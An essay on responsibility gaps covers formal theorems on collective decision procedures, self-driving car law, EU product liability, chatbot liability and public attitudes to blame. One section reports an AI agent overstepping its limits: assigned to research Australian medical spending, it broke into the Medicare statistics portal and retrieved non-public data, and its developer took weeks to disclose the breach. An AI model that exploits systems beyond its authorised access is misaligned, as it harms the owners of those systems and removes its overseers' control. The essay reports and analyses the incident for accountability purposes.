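A group can produce a result that none of its members controlled, even if each fully controlled their own part. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have studied mathematically which decision procedures allow this and how designers could avoid them. Many start from a principle Frankfurt stated in 1969, that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt himself argued against the principle, using cases like that of the neuroscientist. The principle gives only a necessary condition for responsibility, but the formal work turns it into a definition, under which an agent is responsible for a harm if the harm occurred and, at some point beforehand, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

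### Two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers simultaneously choose version A or B of an update, each for their half of a system, and the system fails if their choices differ. One picks A and the other picks B. Either could have prevented the failure by switching versions, but neither could know or control what their colleague would choose, so neither had a strategy that guaranteed success. On this definition, nobody is responsible. The same is true if their choices are swapped, so both failing outcomes are gaps.

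If she instead sees his choice before making hers, she can prevent a failure by copying it, so she is responsible if the system fails. He isn't, because she could have picked the other version whatever he did. The gap closes because she has more information, even though neither reviewer has more versions to choose from than before.

Road rules work similarly. Jiang and Naumov (2025) note in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that a give-way sign determines which driver must respond to the other's actions, and therefore which of them is responsible for a crash.

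### Order and vetoes

With more than two people, the order in which they choose also affects how many of them are responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a dance team of one woman and two men that must send out a woman and a man in the same colour. Suppose all three choose different colours. If they chose independently, nobody is responsible. If the woman chose first, both men are responsible, because either could have matched her. If she chose last, only she is responsible.

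Logicians call it diffusion when several agents are responsible for the same outcome. Kiener's abundance is a similar idea, though he does not require that anyone could have prevented the harm alone. Diffusion can lead each person to leave the problem to the others, or to blame them afterwards. But *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that if two agents act in turn and see each other's moves, they avoid diffusion completely only if one of them is a dictator, able to force any result from the start. The reviewer who chooses second is a dictator in this sense, since she alone decides whether the system works.

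Sometimes a gap remains whoever decides first. In many American states, a death row prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses and an innocent prisoner is executed. The governor could not overrule the board, and the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life, because the governor might have refused. So neither is responsible, and letting the governor decide first only reverses their positions. This is hard to accept, since the board's refusal made the execution certain. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi 2023) treats making an outcome certain as a second form of responsibility, but proves that some gaps remain even if we count both forms.

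The gap arises because preventing the execution takes two parties, whereas if causing a harm takes several parties, each of them can prevent it alone. American Minuteman II missiles, for example, launch only if the President gives the order and two officers turn their keys simultaneously. Naumov and Tao (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* that all three are responsible for a launch. But if the country needs a launch and the missiles stay in their silos, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch alone. A designer who uses vetoes therefore has to decide which outcome is the harmful one. If the hospital let two clinicians each veto the cancellation of an urgent scan, both would be responsible for a bad cancellation, but neither could ensure that a true duplicate was cancelled.

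Naumov and Tao also prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone sees all earlier moves has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process unfolds, one agent can at some point force either result. The theorem requires somebody to be responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. A procedure can avoid gaps for bad outcomes alone without a dictator, as the missile rule does for launches. The theorem fails once there is a third possible result, because someone may then be able to block each result without being able to force any.

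### Gaps, fragments and dictators

*Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) uses a less demanding definition, under which a person is responsible for a feature of an outcome if their action helped to cause it and another action would have been less likely to do so. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to specify Grand Central Station or Café Central, and they go to different places. If each friend was equally likely to go to either place, neither could have improved the odds of meeting, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

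This definition suggests another way to help the two reviewers. If their team normally uses version A, a reviewer who picks B has chosen the option more likely to cause a failure and is responsible if one occurs, even though both reviewers chose at the same time. The strategic definition would still leave a gap, because picking A would not have guaranteed success.

Braham and van Hees want a group decision procedure to have three properties. It should have no gaps, which they call voids, so that someone is responsible for every feature of every outcome. It should have no dictator. And it should not fragment responsibility, meaning that the people responsible for an outcome should not each be responsible for different features of it. For example, suppose a hiring committee is choosing between Ben and Alice, who are both theorists, and Charlie, who is an econometrician. The votes are tied,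 and the chair's vote for Ben decides it. The chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome, but the member who voted for Alice is responsible only for the hiring of a theorist, and the member who voted for Charlie only for the hiring of a man.

Their theorem is that a procedure with neither gaps nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship. It covers any procedure with finitely many options and at least three possible outcomes, although later papers often describe it as a result about committees that vote on several criteria.

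The proof starts from a procedure with neither defect. Anyone responsible for one feature of an outcome must then be responsible for all of its features. Braham and van Hees assume that when everyone does whatever most favours some outcome *x*, they are also doing their best to avoid contributing to any other outcome, so none of them could be responsible if *x* failed to occur. Since that would be a gap, *x* must occur, which means the whole group can force it by acting together.

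Suppose the smallest group that can force *x* has several members. One member switches to favouring *y*, while everyone outside the group favours *z*. By similar reasoning, the result must be *x*, *y* or *z*. The paper also shows that if people get the outcome they favour while everyone else favours other outcomes, they can always force that outcome. So the result can't be *z*, because the outsiders could then force *z* against a group able to force *x*. It can't be *x* either, because the remaining members could then force *x* without the one who switched, and they would be a smaller group. The result must therefore be *y*, which means that the member who switched can force *y* alone. A further step shows that this member can also force *x* alone, so the smallest group has only one member. Every outcome therefore has one person who can force it, and this must always be the same person, since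 two people cannot force different outcomes at once.

The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it covers every feature of every outcome, and Braham and van Hees admit that many features, such as a candidate's baldness, don't matter. They prefer fragmentation to gaps or dictators, but warn that it makes shares of responsibility harder to compare and easier to dispute. Fragmentation often seems right for harm by AI. The developer of the scheduling agent should answer for how it recognises duplicates, and the manager for letting it cancel bookings without approval.

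### Committees that vote on criteria

Some committees vote on separate questions and derive their decision from the answers. Suppose three people vote on whether a job candidate is a good researcher, a good teacher and a reliable administrator, and they invite her to an interview only if a majority says yes to each question. Each member says no to a different question. Every question gets two yes votes out of three, so the committee invites a candidate whom all its members think unsuitable. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and Philip Pettit concludes that no member is responsible for the invitation. Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have prevented it by voting no on every question, even those where they believed the answer was yes.

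*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) shows when members can avoid responsibility for a decision without leaving a gap. It covers committees of at least three in which a lone dissenter can never settle a question. A vote avoids a decision as well as possible if no other vote is both at least as good at avoiding it whatever the other members do and better in some cases. Members who cast such a vote are not responsible for the decision. A gap is then possible exactly when some such vote would still produce the decision if every member cast it.

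So there are no gaps if each criterion always counts in the same direction, as in the hiring case. Gaps can arise when a criterion can count either way. Suppose a government committee should adopt a farming policy only if it creates no inequality and produces a food surplus exactly when the country needs one. If all three experts say that the policy would produce an unneeded surplus, the committee rejects it. No expert could have cast a different vote that was generally better at avoiding rejection, so nobody is responsible if the rejection was a mistake.

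A middle option can also leave nobody responsible. If a committee invites candidates who meet every criterion, turns down those who meet none and discusses the rest, nobody is responsible when a discussion takes place, because none of the votes a member can cast is generally better than the others at avoiding a discussion. This hardly matters for job candidates, but it would matter for a safety panel that could approve an AI system, withdraw it or postpone the decision, if the system stayed in use in the meantime.

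### Being responsible for the gap

The clemency board could not guarantee the prisoner's life, but it could have prevented the gap by supporting clemency, because the governor would then have been responsible for any execution. *Higher-Order Responsibility* calls the board second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the death. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible, and otherwise the chair is second-order responsible. If the chair was ill and had no replacement, there is a second-order gap, for which somebody may be third-order responsible, and so on.

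They prove that this series always ends. If *n* agents each act once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable, somebody is responsible for it at some order no higher than *n*. They prefer this to holding a whole group responsible, because its members can keep blaming one another.

Second-order responsibility can also fall on whoever chose the procedure. Suppose a manager decides whether the two reviewers choose at the same time or in turn. If she has them choose at the same time and they differ, neither is responsible for the failure, but she is second-order responsible because she could have ensured that one of them would be by having them choose in turn. She may have had a good reason, since reviewers who work independently often catch mistakes that they would miss if one copied the other. Being responsible for the gap is different from being responsible for the harm. Somebody hurt by the failure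 could ask the manager why she set up the review that way, but would still have nobody to hold responsible for the mismatch itself.

Checking a procedure for gaps is easy when there are few enough combinations of choices to write them all out. But each extra yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations, and 50 decisions give more than a thousand trillion. A logical formula can describe the same procedure much more briefly, so Jiang and Naumov ask how hard it is to check for gaps using the formula. Their main result is that deciding whether responsibility up to order *d* closes every gap is Π₂<sub>*d*+1</sub>-complete.

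The subscript, 2*d* + 1, is the number of parts in the question, which alternate between "for every" and "there is". For ordinary responsibility, *d* is 1, so the question has three parts: for every harmful combination of choices, is there an agent with an action that would have prevented the harm for every later choice by the others? Each further order adds two parts. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any problem of this form. No method can solve all such problems efficiently unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This limit applies to checking arbitrary procedures. Designers can often avoid it by choosing a simple procedure, such as one where the last person sees everything and can stop the harm alone.

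### What the definition omits

Closing a gap in this formal sense may not settle who is morally responsible. Jiang and Naumov describe an uncle who braked at a yellow light. A lorry too heavy to stop hit him from behind and broke his neck. Under the strategic definition, the uncle is responsible for the collision and the lorry's driver is not, because the uncle could have prevented it by driving on. Most people would first ask whether the lorry had been following too closely, but the model begins after its driver chose that distance. The same problem arises with Williams's lorry driver, who is responsible for the child's death if the model includes his decision to drive that day, but not if it begins when the child runs out.

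Intentions make no difference either. The reviewer who chooses second is equally responsible whether she sabotaged the system or clicked on the wrong version. Some versions of the theory do take knowledge into account. If Alice holds out a long straw and a short one, Bob has a winning move but can't tell which it is, so Naumov and Tao do not count him as responsible for losing. The usual epistemic condition on responsibility also covers what a person could have been expected to find out.

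The definition also doesn't require the arrangement to be fair. A company could close its responsibility gaps by having its most junior employee choose last, with the power to stop any harm but only a few seconds to use it. That employee would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for harm they had little control over.

The largest omission is whether an AI agent can be morally responsible. If it can't, a gap remains whenever the reviewer who chooses second is an AI agent, because that agent alone is responsible on the strategic definition. Having the agent choose first and a person second, which is a form of human approval, would help provided the person has time to compare the versions. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that responsibility for artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers, but their theorems do not show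 that these people could have prevented the harm.

The same difficulty affects *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026), which looks for ways to divide decisions among agents so that at least *k* of them are responsible for every harm. The paper proves that if any division achieves this, *k* agents are enough, and it gives an efficient algorithm for finding such a division. In its main example, a company replaces one AI agent with several, so that at least two of them could each have prevented any harm that occurs. This helps protect against a single faulty or rogue agent, whether or not AI agents can be responsible. But it gives the victims nobody to hold responsible unless some of the agents are people.

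In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) reach a more pessimistic result about groups of people and AI agents. They set four requirements for dividing responsibility among individuals. Those responsible must have contributed causally, nobody's share may exceed what they could predict, at least one share must be more than trivial, and the shares must add up to the whole. They prove that no division meets all four once the AI agents are autonomous enough and people and agents influence one another in a loop. The theorem holds only within their model, and the last requirement treats responsibility as a fixed quantity. Anyone who agrees with Zimmerman that responsibility does not divide like a pie can reject that requirement and hold several people responsible without asking whether their shares add up.

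## Assigning responsibility by role, contract and law

Institutions often decide who must answer for a harm without determining who could have prevented it. Under Kiener's proposal for compulsory answerability, anyone who accepted the job of head of imaging would thereby agree to answer to patients for whatever the scheduling agent did.

This looks rather like the blank check, except that the head of imaging would only have to explain what happened. Kiener thinks that someone who explains takes part in a moral conversation, while someone punished without fault is only acted on by others. His objections to strict criminal liability are therefore much weaker here. Having to explain a death doesn't label anyone a war criminal, and the burden is so light that it hardly matters who profits from the machine.

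The claim that answerability carries little stigma is less certain. A head of imaging whose face appears in the newspapers may already feel punished, and her explanation might help the patient's lawyers. Some legislatures have tried to separate answerability from liability. British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006, for example, stops courts from treating an apology as an admission of liability. This makes apologizing safer, though a lawyer can still look for other evidence of whatever the apology revealed.

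English hospitals already work under something close to strict answerability. Since 2014, a statutory duty of candour has required hospitals to tell patients in person about unexpected incidents that seriously harmed them, give a truthful account, say what further enquiries they will make, and apologise. The duty applies whether or not anyone was at fault. Patients can decline to speak to the hospital's representative, so they have some of the control that Kiener thinks they want. But the regulations define an apology as an expression of sorrow or regret, which is less than Kiener means by an apology. The duty also falls on the organisation, so the patient may hear the account from someone who had nothing to do with the scheduling agent.

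The duties of a role pass to the next person who holds it. If the head of imaging resigned the week after the cancelled scan, her successor would have to answer for it, although Kiener allows only people who were involved to take responsibility. The successor would owe the answer because she accepted the job, which makes her obligation more like an ordinary promise. The patient therefore always has somebody to ask, which is useful if the hospital gives that person the records and the authority to question the developer.

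### Cars that drive themselves

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is one of the most detailed attempts to assign responsibility for an autonomous machine. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and take general responsibility for ensuring that it continues to drive safely and legally. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding. The user must still insure the car, stay fit to drive and take over when the system signals them to.

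The immunity protects users from becoming what Elish calls moral crumple zones, but it doesn't transfer their criminal liability to the company. If a car kills a pedestrian while driving itself, the regulator can fine the company, order changes or withdraw its authorisation, but nobody faces prosecution for dangerous driving in the user's place. The company and its senior managers can be prosecuted for their own misconduct if they give the regulator false safety information or withhold it, and the penalties are higher if someone dies as a result.

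Compensation is covered by a separate Act of 2018, under which the car's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors to investigate what went wrong in crashes, but expressly excludes establishing blame or liability from their role. A bereaved family could receive money from an insurer and an explanation from an inspector. This may serve them well in practice, but the company's duties to supply information are owed to the regulator, so the family cannot insist on an answer from the company or release it from giving one.

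Some carmakers have volunteered to take on liability. In 2015 Håkan Samuelsson, then chief executive of Volvo, said that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. In 2022 *Road & Track* reported that Mercedes-Benz would take legal responsibility while its Drive Pilot system was driving. At first the system worked only in slow traffic on suitable stretches of German motorway, and drivers had to take over when prompted. In 2025 the Chinese company BYD offered to pay for damage that its cars caused while parking themselves, so that owners in China would not need to claim on their insurance.

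These pledges work like the parents' guarantee of a mortgage, which creates a debt without implying that anyone did wrong. They can close a gap in compensation at will, but their value depends on their terms. A promise to accept liability "when the system is driving" leaves room for dispute over who is liable in the seconds after the system has asked the driver to take over. Such a promise may also add little to what product liability law already requires. BYD's offer was more useful to owners than a broad statement of principle because it named a function and told them whom to contact.

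### Compensation for defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by the same date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless.

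The directive also deals with Matthias's point about machines that learn. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. Under the recitals, which explain the directive's aims, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Matthias's manufacturer could not avoid liability by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings. The executive would still get no compensation for his missed meeting, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss.

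The main difficulty for the patient in the hospital case would be proving a defect. A single mistake by an agent that rarely makes them might not be enough, but a design that ignored urgency probably would be. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the developer refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The developer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. Harms of an entirely new kind, which were a problem for Kiener's account of abundance, can therefore also leave a gap in compensation.

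Paying compensation doesn't make anyone morally responsible. The developer's insurer might pay the patient under a settlement in which the developer admits nothing, and the patient would still not know why the hospital let the agent cancel urgent scans. The disclosure rules help a little, since a patient who sues can get documents that she couldn't get just by asking, but people should not have to sue for money to get an explanation.

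### What a chatbot says

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that chatbots create their own kind of responsibility gap. Someone who asserts something normally owes listeners the truth, and someone who makes a promise owes it to the recipient to keep it. These obligations are directed, meaning that a particular person has the standing to complain if they are broken. In one of Löhr's examples, a home assistant tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, which is correct for Hong Kong, and then promises to be more careful. The user seems entitled to hold somebody to these words, but the chatbot doesn't seem able to bear an obligation, and nobody else made the promise.

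Many philosophers reply that the chatbot's owner is responsible for what it says. Löhr disagrees, because he thinks people can't make sense of a conversation with a chatbot unless they attribute the commitments to the chatbot itself. He concludes that either chatbots do not really speak, in which case we have no words for what they do, or we must broaden our idea of responsibility to include them. He prefers the second option.

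A 2024 Canadian ruling suggests that it is often reasonable to hold an AI system's owner responsible. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the airline's website, the reduction was not available after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

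Moffatt had little reason to care whether the chatbot could really make assertions, because he was dealing with an airline, which also communicates with customers through timetables and tickets. Löhr's argument is stronger for an AI companion that talks to someone every day for years. If it promises never to forget a birthday and then forgets, the user may feel wronged by the companion, and a refund from the company would not address that. But the user may be mistaken, as a child may be in feeling betrayed by a toy.

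The ruling is also narrower than it first appears, because the tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a promise. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence, leaving a customer like Moffatt with no claim on this ground. The airline could close that gap by announcing that it will honour whatever fares its chatbot offers. This blank check would be unobjectionable, since it would commit the airline only to paying money.

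### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an AI agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the first weeks from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) and Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cover the apologies that followed.

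| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
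| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises in a blog post |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI described how the model had made the server carry out its instructions, what the model had read and the small test file it had created. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days later. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, points out that OpenAI had lobbyists in Australia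 who knew how to reach ministers' offices.

Stone also separates the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach from the 30 days it then took to tell anyone. The second delay is harder to excuse, because although OpenAI may not have been able to predict what its agent would do in June, it did not need control over the agent to report the breach in August.

The company's apologies partly reflect this difference. SBS News describes the blog post as an apology for not responding properly, while Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) says it also apologized for the breach. In the post, OpenAI promised to explain what it knew, what it had changed and what it would do to rebuild trust. Kwon told the inquiry, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." He called the breaches accidental but told reporters he was sorry for what had happened. According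 to Pearlman, Kwon said OpenAI would in future notify those affected immediately, monitor new models more closely during training, and review its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

On Kiener's account, this amounts to taking answerability. OpenAI was involved in the harm, communicated that it owed Australians an explanation, and sent a senior officer to give one to their elected representatives. The follow-up measures are among the further obligations Kiener expects answerability to bring. But OpenAI acted late. Its September email explained the breach without accepting responsibility, and it apologized only after Albanese had made the matter public.

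OpenAI also kept considerable control over its answers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, and Kwon took no questions from reporters outside the hearing. The company did not respond when a journalist asked whether it thought it had broken any laws. Stone notes that AI companies hold almost all the evidence that the affected organisations would need to work out what happened. An explanation is less useful to people who cannot check it. It also does not cover the cost of the staff who investigated the breach, and when Stone asked how much that was, he found nobody who could tell him.

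There was probably no responsibility gap to close. According to Xinhua, OpenAI said that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that, months before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology firm, OpenAI employees had warned that the company was not monitoring tests properly. If the company ignored such warnings, it was at fault before Kwon said anything, and his apology acknowledged an existing responsibility. A voluntary apology can also make a company look generous for doing what it had to do.

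### Criminal law and the guilty mind

Some Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach, for instance by disconnecting the computer from the internet. In the same article, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained that a prosecution would be hard because most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as intention or knowledge. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot have a guilty mind in law. A prosecutor would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the person or company that deployed it, and OpenAI said that its models had taken "actions we did not intend".

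Requiring a guilty mind is sensible because it keeps courts from convicting people like the lorry driver, but it can also lead prosecutors to focus on whoever was nearest the harm. After the self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, the person behind the wheel eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Löhr recalls. Prosecutors had earlier decided there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The driver's carelessness was easier to describe to a court than the company's decisions about testing, which involved many people over a long time.

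In November 2026 the Australian government accepted proposals to consider a different kind of offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an offence that a company would commit if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would no longer have to show that anyone at the company meant the agent to break into a portal. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2010.

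This offence avoids Kiener's objection to punishment without fault, because failing to take reasonable steps is a fault. It would therefore not apply to a company that had taken them. It would cover cases in which somebody was to blame but the law could not prove it, but not the cases that philosophers call responsibility gaps. Much would depend on what counts as reasonable. If courts asked only whether a company had done what its competitors do, an industry with poor practices could set its own standard.

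The government also plans a regulator with power to penalise AI companies that don't report security incidents quickly or don't allow independent checks of their models. Stone argues for such a legal duty to disclose, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. The plan is close to Kiener's compulsory answerability, with a company in place of the head of imaging. It would penalise a failure to disclose, which a company can control, and leave blame for the breach itself to other laws. With independent checks, the people affected would not have to rely on the company's account of what happened. However, a duty to notify the government would not automatically help the owner of a small website that an agent had damaged.

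### Contracting responsibility away

Companies can use contracts to shift the costs of harm to one another. The developer of the scheduling agent might limit its liability to one year's fees and have the hospital promise to cover any patients' claims. Such terms can be reasonable between organisations with good lawyers, since the hospital may be better able to insure against accidents. But they weaken the developer's incentive to correct the agent, and they are worse if the hospital signed without knowing how the agent recognised duplicates.

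Contracts have less effect on people who never signed them. The patient is not a party to the agreement between the hospital and the developer, so that agreement cannot remove the patient's claims. Even when a consumer has accepted a company's terms, the company cannot exclude its liability under the Product Liability Directive, and British law has long prevented businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. The law gives businesses much more freedom to exclude liability for financial losses, which many mistakes by AI agents are likely to cause.

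A contract can also prevent people from explaining what went wrong. If the developer's terms treat the agent's design and error rates as confidential, the manager may be unable to tell the patient why the agent confused the two requests. Paying somebody else to bear a cost doesn't remove a moral obligation to explain, but a confidentiality clause can make it impossible to meet. A hospital that wants its staff to be answerable should therefore refuse such clauses, or at least insist on an exception for injured patients. It has to do this before buying the agent, while it still has some bargaining power.

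### Holding the AI system to account

The law could also make AI systems responsible for what they do. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make the robots responsible for making good any damage they caused. A victim could then claim against the robot without working out which of its many makers and users had contributed to the harm. Companies are a precedent, since they have no feelings but are legal persons that can own property, make contracts and pay damages.

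But a robot can pay only if somebody gives it money. Its makers or owners would have to pay into a fund, and compulsory insurance does the same without creating a new kind of person. If the fund were too small, the victim would bear the rest of the loss and the people who profited from the robot would owe nothing more. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use such artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. Air Canada's defence shows why a company might want this protection. If the tribunal had accepted that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, Moffatt would have had a claim against a chatbot with no money.

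A more recent proposal, *Law-Following AI* (2025) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would give AI agents legal duties without making them persons. They argue that the law should require agents to obey certain laws, and that developers should design them to refuse illegal instructions. They worry, among other things, that people could use agents to do things that would be crimes if a human employee did them. If the law could treat an agent as having broken a rule, courts would have a clearer basis for asking who should have prevented the violation. This would help with part of the problem Hattie describes, but a prosecutor would still need a reason to hold the company responsible for what the agent did.

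None of this would give the patient someone to answer for the cancelled scan. The agent could explain, perhaps accurately, why it treated the two requests as duplicates. But if the explanation were false, the patient could only complain to the hospital or the developer. Löhr's broader notion of responsibility might still be useful in conversation, where people expect a chatbot to correct its mistakes and stick to what it has said. A company could build a chatbot to meet those expectations and remain responsible itself when it doesn't.

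## Whether answering is enough when nobody can be blamed

If the manager takes responsibility in the way Kiener proposed in 2022, the patient has somebody who must explain the cancelled scan but still nobody to blame for it. Better design and clearer roles can also ensure that somebody could have stopped the agent or must answer for it, but they can't make a careful person deserve blame. Whether that matters depends on what people want from blame and how much of that an honest answer could give them.

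### The retribution gap

Retribution means punishing people because they deserve it, in proportion to the wrong they did, rather than to deter anyone. Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that robots will increasingly cause harm for which people want retribution but nobody deserves punishment. He calls this a retribution gap and thinks it is harder to close than a gap in compensation. A legislature can get victims compensated by making manufacturers strictly liable or setting up an insurance fund, but it cannot make an innocent person deserve punishment.

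Danaher relies partly on psychology. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's rules even at a cost to themselves, and brain research suggests that they enjoy doing so. They may say that they favour deterrence, but the penalties they choose depend on how blameworthy the offender was. According to the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, people are also unlikely to support restorative justice if it ignores what the offender deserves. In restorative justice, offender and victim usually meet to discuss how to repair the harm. People may therefore be dissatisfied with Kiener's proposal, which mostly offers victims a conversation.

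The rest of the argument concerns desert. Danaher doubts that robots have the mental capacities that make blame appropriate. He thinks retribution requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and the robots' makers often won't have shown any of these. Sometimes they will share some of the blame, but too little to match the harm. Suppose ten engineers each overlook a minor flaw and the car they built kills a family. Each may deserve a reproach, but ten reproaches will seem inadequate to the relatives. So a retribution gap can remain even when the makers are partly at fault.

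Danaher accepts that such a gap is not unjust by retributive standards, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. But he worries that frustrated people may punish a scapegoat. Many people think this happened to General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the American military executed in 1946 for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know about the atrocities. Others may lose trust in the courts and take revenge themselves. People also readily get angry with machines, like the hotel owner in the comedy *Fawlty Towers* who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher suggests that manufacturers might exploit this tendency to avoid blame, by building robots that attract such anger.

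A patient who hears that nobody deserves punishment might similarly turn on the clinician, the only one of the three the patient has met. But much of Danaher's evidence concerns harm with an obvious culprit, and someone who wants a thief punished may not want to blame anyone for an accident. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, add that the evidence for natural retributivism is mixed, and that some psychologists explain punishment by its social benefits.

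### What people say after a machine does harm

Kneer and Christen tested Danaher's idea with a version of Sparrow's case. They recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept the answers of the 307 who passed their checks. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read that the pilot was either an experienced human called Woods or EMEX2, an AI system able to take its own decisions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

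Participants were quite willing to hold the AI system morally responsible, and they partly excused humans who worked with such a system. This supports Danaher's worry that people will blame the wrong target. But the participants rated responsibility, and people can call a machine responsible without wanting to punish it. The bombing was also an obvious war crime, so people may react differently to accidents.

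Two experiments about bail produced a different pattern of answers. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, took real cases from Broward County, Florida, where courts had used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Each participant read about eight defendants, four assessed by an AI program and four by a human. The program or human advised a judge in one experiment and made the bail decision in the other. Participants learned whether each defendant got bail and whether that defendant reoffended within two years. They then rated from −3 to 3 how much they agreed with statements about the adviser or decision-maker, such as that it should justify its advice, deserved blame, or should compensate those harmed.

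Lima and colleagues ran two experiments, with 200 people in the first and 194 in the second, all living in the United States. In both, participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify itself, and least that it deserved blame or owed compensation. They expected almost as much justification from AI advisers as from human ones (a difference of about 0.17 points), and there was no significant difference between AI and human decision-makers. They also blamed AI and humans to a similar degree.

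This may not mean that people care more about answers than about blame. Judges have to give reasons even when their decisions turn out well, so participants may have been describing a judge's job rather than what anyone owes after a harm. They could also agree with as many statements as they liked, so they never had to choose between getting an answer and having someone to blame. Lima and colleagues suspect that the setting lowered the ratings for compensation, since at least 21 American states paid nothing to people they had wrongly imprisoned.

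The two sets of results may be compatible. Reoffending is hard to predict, so a bail decision that turns out badly can still look reasonable, whereas bombing people who have surrendered looks like a deliberate wrong. Perhaps people mainly want reasons in the first kind of case and a culprit in the second. The cancelled scan is more like the bail decision, though the patient may not see it that way.

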